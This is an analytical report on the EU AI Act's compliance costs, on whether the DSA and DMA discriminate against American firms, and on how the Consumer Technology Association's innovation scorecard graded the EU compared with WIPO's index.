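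### Estimates of the AI Act's cost

The best-known estimates of the AI Act's cost are from 2021 and concern the Commission's draft. The Commission expected the provider of a high-risk system worth about €170,000 to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, a total of 5 to 9 percent of the system's value.

The Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, which is a set of internal procedures. The study behind the Commission's figures estimated that setting one up would cost a company €193,000 to €330,000. For a startup with €2 million in annual turnover, that would be 10 to 17 percent of the year's total, which supports Shapiro's point about small firms. The adopted Act lets the smallest companies use a simpler version of the system.

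The Center for Data Innovation gave a much higher estimate, projecting that the act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent. The center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank critical of EU technology law. Researchers from the Brussels think tank CEPS, which had worked on the Commission's cost study, objected that the center had applied the cost of high-risk systems to all spending on AI. The Commission expected only 5 to 15 percent of systems to be high-risk. On that assumption, the €31 billion would fall to between €1.6 billion and €4.7 billion.

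Both estimates predate the duties for general-purpose models and the 2026 amendment, so neither is a good guide to the current law. The Commission's figure for a single system is probably more useful, as long as a small company adds the cost of its quality management system.

### Whether the rules discriminate

In its letter to USTR, CTA supports its charge of discrimination with numbers. In April 2023 the Commission named the first 19 services subject to the DSA's extra duties. By CTA's count, 16 were American, two were Chinese (AliExpress and TikTok) and one, the clothing retailer Zalando, was European. In September 2023 the Commission designated six companies as gatekeepers under the DMA. Five were American (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft) and one, ByteDance, was Chinese. Together they ran 22 "core platform services", such as search engines and app stores.

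By May 2024 the Commission had added Booking to its list of gatekeepers. Consumer Technology Association (2025) calls Booking a "U.S. travel technology company". ITIF (2026), which also considers the DMA discriminatory, counts only five of the seven gatekeepers as American, so it evidently does not count Booking as American. Both counts are defensible, because the parent company, Booking Holdings, has its headquarters in Connecticut, but Booking.com started in the Netherlands and is still run from Amsterdam.

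Booking.com was also one of the first 19 services designated under the DSA. If it counts as European, the number of American services falls from 16 to 15 and the number of European services rises to two. American companies run a large majority of the services either way, but CTA's statement that the Commission designated no European gatekeepers depends on whether Booking counts as European.

CTA's DSA figures were also two and a half years old when it sent the letter. The Commission had since added services such as Temu and Shein, which have Chinese origins, and the pornography site XVideos, which has a Czech operator. CTA complains that the first 19 services had to comply seven months before everyone else, but the gap was just under six months, from 25 August 2023 to 17 February 2024.

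Neither the DSA nor the DMA mentions nationality. The DSA's threshold is 45 million users, about a tenth of the EU's population. A company normally qualifies as a DMA gatekeeper if it has €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, and runs a core platform service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. American companies run most services of that size, so almost any size threshold would apply mostly to them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's Heiber (2025) calls the result de facto discrimination, meaning discrimination in effect even if the text is neutral.

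CTA argues that there is no clear evidence that a service is riskier because it is large. This claim is too strong when applied to the DSA, because the same scam or illegal post can reach more people on a larger service, although a small site can be worse per user. Size is closer to the purpose of the DMA, because a company that controls access to many customers can impose terms on the businesses that need to reach them.

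Lawmakers can set a neutral threshold with the aim of catching certain companies. Auer testified to a House committee that even the DMA's framers had pitched it as a tool to target American success. The best-known example comes from Andreas Schwab, the German member who steered the law through the European Parliament. He told the Financial Times in 2021 that the EU should concentrate on the biggest companies and not add a European gatekeeper just to please President Biden. Schwab was defending a focus on size, but he clearly had particular companies in mind.

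The DMA covers only a list of core platform services. Music streaming is not on it, so Spotify's streaming business stays outside the DMA however large it becomes. That helps CTA's case, though the list also leaves out American streaming services such as Netflix.

EU politicians reply that they are simply enforcing the law. After the first DMA fines, Anna Cavazzini, who chairs the European Parliament's internal market committee, denied that the EU was starting a "tech war" in response to American tariffs. She said in European Interest's *Chair Anna Cavazzini reacts to first Commission decision on Apple and Meta* that companies could avoid fines by complying. This answers the charge of biased enforcement, but not the complaint that legislators designed the rules around American companies.

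A stronger reply is that the same laws also bind European companies. Zalando sued to avoid the DSA's extra duties and lost in September 2025. American companies can also benefit from the rules. Apple's fine was for preventing app makers from directing users to cheaper offers outside its App Store. Many of those app makers are American, so some of CTA's smaller members may gain from the law CTA opposes.

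It is harder to show that the AI Act discriminates against American firms, because it covers every provider that sells in Europe. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for ITIF, Nagrath (2026) argues that American firms will still bear most of the cost. Of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the computing threshold for "systemic risk", seven are American and one is European. American chatbots receive more than 95 percent of European chatbot traffic, and Chinese ones receive 0.03 percent. But these figures mostly reflect American companies' success in Europe, and Mistral or DeepSeek would have the same duties if it had those customers.

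Nagrath has a better point about fines, because the Act bases the maximum on a company's worldwide turnover, not its AI revenue. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in fiscal year 2025 and projected annual AI revenue of about $13 billion. As a developer of general-purpose models, it could be fined up to 3 percent of its turnover, or about $8.5 billion, which is nearly two thirds of that AI revenue. Any diversified company, including a European one such as Siemens, could face a fine that is large relative to its AI revenue, though authorities would have to justify a fine near the maximum.

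The evidence of discrimination is considerable for the DMA, where legislators chose both the thresholds and the services with a few companies in mind. It is weaker for the DSA and weakest for the AI Act. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) proposes investigating the DMA under Section 301, a US law that permits trade retaliation, if talks with the Commission fail. CTA supports using that law against "genuinely unfair foreign practices" but wants the government to use it with restraint.

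### What the EU concedes by simplifying its rules

The EU's decision to simplify its digital laws supports part of CTA's case. According to GMF, the Commission aims to "radically lighten the regulatory load and related costs", which suggests that it considers the current load heavy. The lack of standards that led to the delay of the high-risk duties also supports CTA.

But the EU has not accepted that its rules caused its lag or that they discriminate. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in her State of the Union address that "we set our own standards, we set our own regulations". The changes to the AI Act mostly affect deadlines, paperwork and scope. In 2025 Meyers expected the real burden to be the Act's substantive demands on companies, and those largely remain for high-risk systems.

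Not every European who wants simpler rules shares CTA's view of the DSA. Constantin (2026), in *Vittorio Colao on AI and copyright*, reports that Colao, a former Vodafone chief executive and Italian digital minister, called the AI Act too complex and the GDPR a problem but backed the DSA.

Simplifying the rules also has drawbacks. Critics told GMF's delegation that the Commission had gone from championing technology rules to undermining them, which leaves companies unsure which rules will apply. Companies that prepared early for the original August 2026 deadline for high-risk AI systems also spent money that slower competitors could put off spending.

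The EU also continues to propose new digital laws. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would strengthen consumer protection online. In a statement the same day, CCIA objected that the act overlaps with existing law (Peters, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules Despite Commission’s Recent Pledge*).

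## How CTA's Global Innovation Scorecard grades Europe

The EU was in the top tier of CTA's country ranking when Shapiro attacked European regulation in April 2024, but CTA moved it down nine months later. The Consumer Technology Association's *2025 CTA Global Innovation Scorecard* (2025) grades 74 countries, plus the EU as a whole, in 16 categories such as tax, broadband and self-driving vehicles. It uses 56 indicators and information available by 23 August 2024. CTA turns each country's grades into a score and sorts the countries and the EU into four tiers: 25 Innovation Champions, 21 Innovation Leaders, 20 Innovation Adopters and nine Modest Innovators.

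Singapore came first with 3.529, ahead of the United States with 3.410. The EU scored 2.726, which made it an Innovation Leader. CTA attributes the EU's fall mainly to "arbitrary restrictions on where data is routed and stored" and to limits on freedom on social media platforms.

No category in the scorecard measures AI law, so the fall does not reflect CTA's view of the AI Act. The Act had also been in force for only three weeks at the cut-off date. In his introduction, Shapiro writes that governments should set guardrails for AI without demanding approval "at every turn", but CTA did not grade countries on this.

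The Consumer Technology Association's *2023 International Innovation Scorecard* (2023) included an AI category. A country got an A if it had a national AI strategy and held public consultations, however strict its rules were. CTA dropped the category from the next edition, in 2025.

### Four editions with different criteria

CTA published the scorecard's first edition in April 2018, according to *CTA's International Innovation Scorecard Debuts at CES on the Hill* (O'Keefe, 2018). The 2019 figures come from *New CTA International Ranking Lists 16 Countries Leading in Innovation Friendliness* (Flores, 2019) and *Estonia tops new innovation ranking* (Emerging Europe, 2019).

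| Edition | Countries, besides the EU | Indicators | Categories | Countries in the top tier | EU in the top tier? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 38 | 25 | 12 | 13 | No |
| 2019 | 61 | 28 | 14 | 16 | No |
| 2023 | 70 | 40 | 17 | 24 | Yes |
| 2025 | 74 | 56 | 16 | 25 | No |

CTA says the EU has fallen off the winners' platform "for the first time". That is true, but the EU had only been on it once, in 2023.

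The 2023 edition had no category for data flows or digital platforms. The GDPR, which restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU, had applied since 2018, so the main change on data was that CTA began to grade it. The DSA is a better example of a new policy, since its duties for the largest services began in August 2023. Singapore's rise is equally hard to interpret, since it went from 15th place to first as CTA added 16 indicators, according to The Star's *Singapore tops global innovation ranking of over 70 countries* (2025).

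The categories have changed with the technology industry's interests. In 2018 CTA graded countries on ride-sharing, short-term home rentals and drones, and in 2025 it added blockchain. Portugal lost its place in the top tier in 2019 because, as Flores explained, it had pressed rental websites to share data with the government. By 2025 CTA no longer graded home rentals, and Portugal had returned to the top tier.

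### How close the EU came to the top tier

CTA does not publish its formula, but readers can reconstruct it from the printed grades. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0. A plus adds about a third of a point and a minus subtracts a third, except that a D- is worth half a point. All categories count equally. CTA appears to divide the total by 17, although there are 16 categories.

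Austria has the lowest score in the top tier, and Belgium has the same published score as the EU:

| Category | EU | Austria | Belgium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air and water quality | A- | A- | A- |
| Diversity | B- | B | B+ |
| Cross-border data flows | C | C | C |
| Blockchain | B | A | B |
| Broadband | B- | B- | B+ |
| Technology trade | B | B | B- |
| Telehealth | A | B | B |
| Digital platforms | D | D | C |
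| Fundamental freedoms | B+ | A- | A |
| Skilled workforce | B- | B+ | B- |
| Legal environment | B+ | A | A- |
| Resilience and digital government | A- | A- | A- |
| Research and development | B+ | A- | A- |
| Startups and small business | B+ | B+ | B+ |
| Tax | B- | D | D+ |
| Self-driving vehicles | C | C | D |
| Total points | 46.34 | 47.01 | 46.34 |
| Total divided by 17 | 2.726 | 2.765 | 2.726 |
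| Score CTA published | 2.726 | 2.765 | 2.726 |

The same method reproduces the scores of Singapore, the United States and every EU member to within about 0.001. The divisor of 17 may be left over from the 2023 edition, which had 17 categories. It lowers every score by about 6 percent and hardly affects the order. For countries with one missing grade, such as Switzerland, the divisor is 16.

Raising a grade by one full letter in any category therefore adds about 0.06 to the score. The EU was 0.04 behind Austria, so one such improvement would have taken it to 2.785 and back into the top tier. CTA does not say where the boundary is, but it must lie between the scores of Austria (2.765) and Lithuania (2.746), the best country in the second tier.

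Austria stayed in the top tier and the EU did not, although both got a C for data flows and a D for platforms. The two policies that CTA blames therefore do not explain the difference. Austria did better on its legal system, workforce and treatment of cryptocurrency, among other things, and this outweighed its D for tax. CTA is right that a better grade for either data flows or platforms would have kept the EU in the top tier. But so would a B for self-driving vehicles, which a country gets for allowing tests of cars that need no human driver under certain conditions.

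Belgium also fell from the top tier in 2025, with the same total as the EU but different grades. It did better than the EU in areas including platforms, civil liberties and broadband, but worse on tax, telehealth and self-driving vehicles. An improvement of one full letter grade would have put Belgium ahead of Austria too.

### Different grades under the same platform law

For platforms, CTA gives an A to countries that explicitly protect them from liability for what users post and have no special rules for very large services. A country gets a B if platforms have this protection by default but may have to remove certain content once notified. It gets a C if the government can make arbitrary removal requests under rules that are neither clearly defined nor limited by law. The EU gets a D, the grade for singling out very large platforms or search engines, as the DSA does. Countries that ban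 platforms get an F.

In the platform category, Egypt and Saudi Arabia both got a C, a better grade than the EU's. That ranking is hard to defend even from a company's point of view, since a company can read its DSA duties in advance and challenge them in court. CTA grades civil liberties separately, giving both countries an F and the EU a B+, but the platform category counts just as much. Under CTA's scoring, the EU would return to the top tier if it replaced its rules for large services with vague censorship orders.

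The DSA applies in all 27 member states, but CTA gave them different grades for platforms. Eighteen got a D, Belgium got a C, and eight got a B: Czechia, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. CTA says it grades member states separately because it should not penalise them for policies they did not choose. By that reasoning, CTA would disregard the DSA for all 27 states, not only for the eight that got a B.

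The difference is large enough to change the tier of countries near the boundary. With a D, Portugal would drop from 2.803 to about 2.69 and leave the top tier. With a B, Lithuania would rise to about 2.86 and enter it. National laws might explain some of the differences, but CTA gives no reasons for individual grades. It gives Germany a D, although it cites Germany's treatment of Nazi content as an example of a B policy.

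Thirteen of the 27 member states are in the top tier, the same number as in 2023. This is consistent with the EU's demotion, since the other 14 pull the European average down. CTA could therefore demote the EU and honour European governments at the same event. Ministers from Estonia, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden accepted awards on stage at CES, according to *Consumer Technology Association Announces New Global Innovation Champions* (Ambrosio, 2025). That announcement listed the EU among the Innovation Leaders without mentioning its demotion.

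It is also unclear what some of the EU's grades measure. The tax category compares the top rates of corporate and personal income tax, which member states set. CTA gives the EU a B- in this category without saying whether the grade is an average.

### Data flows and the error about Brazil

CTA grades data flows on a points system. A country loses one point each for laws that require companies to store data locally, laws that restrict how they transfer it, and laws that require "data mirroring". It gains two points if it has none of these laws. It gains one point for taking part in international talks on easing data flows and one for letting users' consent determine where their data goes. It gains two more for joining the privacy scheme of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of Pacific Rim economies.

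A country with a total of 1 or more gets an A, 0 or -1 gets a C, and anything lower gets an F. There is no B or D, so a single point can move a country by two letters. EU countries cannot earn two of the points because none of them belongs to APEC. CTA also describes local storage laws and mirroring laws in the same words, so a country could lose two points for one law.

The EU and all its members got a C, the same grade as China and Russia, while India, Pakistan and Indonesia got an A. Nine months later, in its letter to USTR, CTA complained that Indonesia planned to expand its data localisation mandate. A country with such a mandate can still get an A if it earns enough points elsewhere, so the grade is a poor guide to whether a company can move its data.

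In the same letter, CTA told USTR that Brazil had "unfortunately" earned a D- for data flows. Brazil's grade in that category was an A, one of its best, and the category has no D-. The D- was for technology trade, where Brazil does badly partly because it has not joined the Information Technology Agreement, a World Trade Organization deal to remove tariffs on technology products. Two pages later, CTA correctly gives this as the reason for a low score.

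### The American viewpoint

CTA admits that its criteria "reflect a United States viewpoint" and calls this a bias, which it says it counters with transparency, third-party sources and openness to suggestions. When the first edition came out, Security Magazine quoted Shapiro as wanting to judge countries "from a uniquely American perspective".

CTA uses outside sources for 11 of the 16 categories, including Freedom House and the Cato Institute for civil liberties and the World Justice Project for the rule of law. Some of the data is old, such as the World Bank's 2020 figures on starting a business, from a series the bank has since discontinued. CTA grades the other five categories (data flows, platforms, blockchain, telehealth and self-driving vehicles) by its own rules and cites no outside source for those grades. The two categories it blames for the EU's fall are among these five.

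The claim of transparency is partly fair. CTA publishes every grade and the criteria for it, so a reader can reconstruct the scores. But CTA doesn't publish the formula, the boundaries between tiers or the reasons for the grades it assigns itself.

CTA's viewpoint is clearest in the platform category, where the description of an A closely matches American law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most liability for users' posts, and CTA lobbies to put similar protection into trade agreements. Only the United States, Japan and Rwanda got an A in this category.

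CTA sometimes grades others above its own country. Singapore beat the United States in 2025, and Emerging Europe reported that Estonia, Switzerland and Finland did so in 2019. The United States got a C for telehealth, while the EU got an A.

### How WIPO's index differs

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, publishes a larger ranking, the Global Innovation Index. WIPO's *GII 2025 results* (2025) ranks 139 economies on 78 indicators. Switzerland came first, followed by Sweden, the United States, South Korea and Singapore. Four EU countries were in the top ten: Sweden, Finland, the Netherlands and Denmark.

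Mostly the same countries appear near the top of both rankings. China is the large exception. WIPO ranks it 10th, while CTA gives it a score of 1.875, which puts it in the third tier and 58th of the 75 results, below Russia and Saudi Arabia. WIPO counts both the conditions for innovation and what a country produces, and China files more patents than any other country and has 24 of the world's 100 leading innovation clusters. CTA mostly grades conditions and policies, and it gave China an F for platforms, civil liberties and blockchain.

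CTA's scorecard is a reasonable way to judge how open a country is to innovators. Shapiro told the audience at CES that it covers freedom of speech and other fundamental freedoms as well as red tape and investment, The Star reported. But the scorecard cannot show that the policies CTA favours cause innovation, because those policies are part of the score. O'Keefe wrote in 2018 that the results "prove that innovation thrives" in countries with civil and economic liberties, but they show only that such countries do well on a test that gives points for those liberties. For the same reason, the EU's score of 2.726 is little evidence of how much its regulation has reduced innovation.

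WIPO's index also has a statistical audit, by Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025), in *Global Innovation Index 2025*. The auditors work for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, so they are not entirely independent on the subject of Europe, but CTA reports no outside audit of its scorecard.

The European Commission also grades the EU on innovation and, like CTA, has an interest in the result. The Commission's *Europe's innovation performance strengthens amidst global competition* (2026) reported that EU innovation performance had improved by 1.7 percentage points in a year.

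### The next edition

CTA has said that the 2027 edition may measure a "nascent trend" of restricting technology, and even the use of AI, to preserve jobs. It is also considering a category for cybersecurity labels on connected devices, and thinks such labels should be voluntary. In August 2026, CTA's scorecard page, *2025 Global Innovation Scorecard* (2025), still showed the 2025 edition. CTA released the last three editions in January, around CES, so the next could appear in January 2027.

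A category on job protection would still miss most of the AI Act. The Act's duties for hiring and worker-management software aim to prevent unfair or unsafe decisions about people, and they leave any limits on replacing workers with AI to other laws. To grade the Act, CTA would have to measure something closer to its own complaints, such as the cost of compliance or how clearly a law defines high-risk uses.
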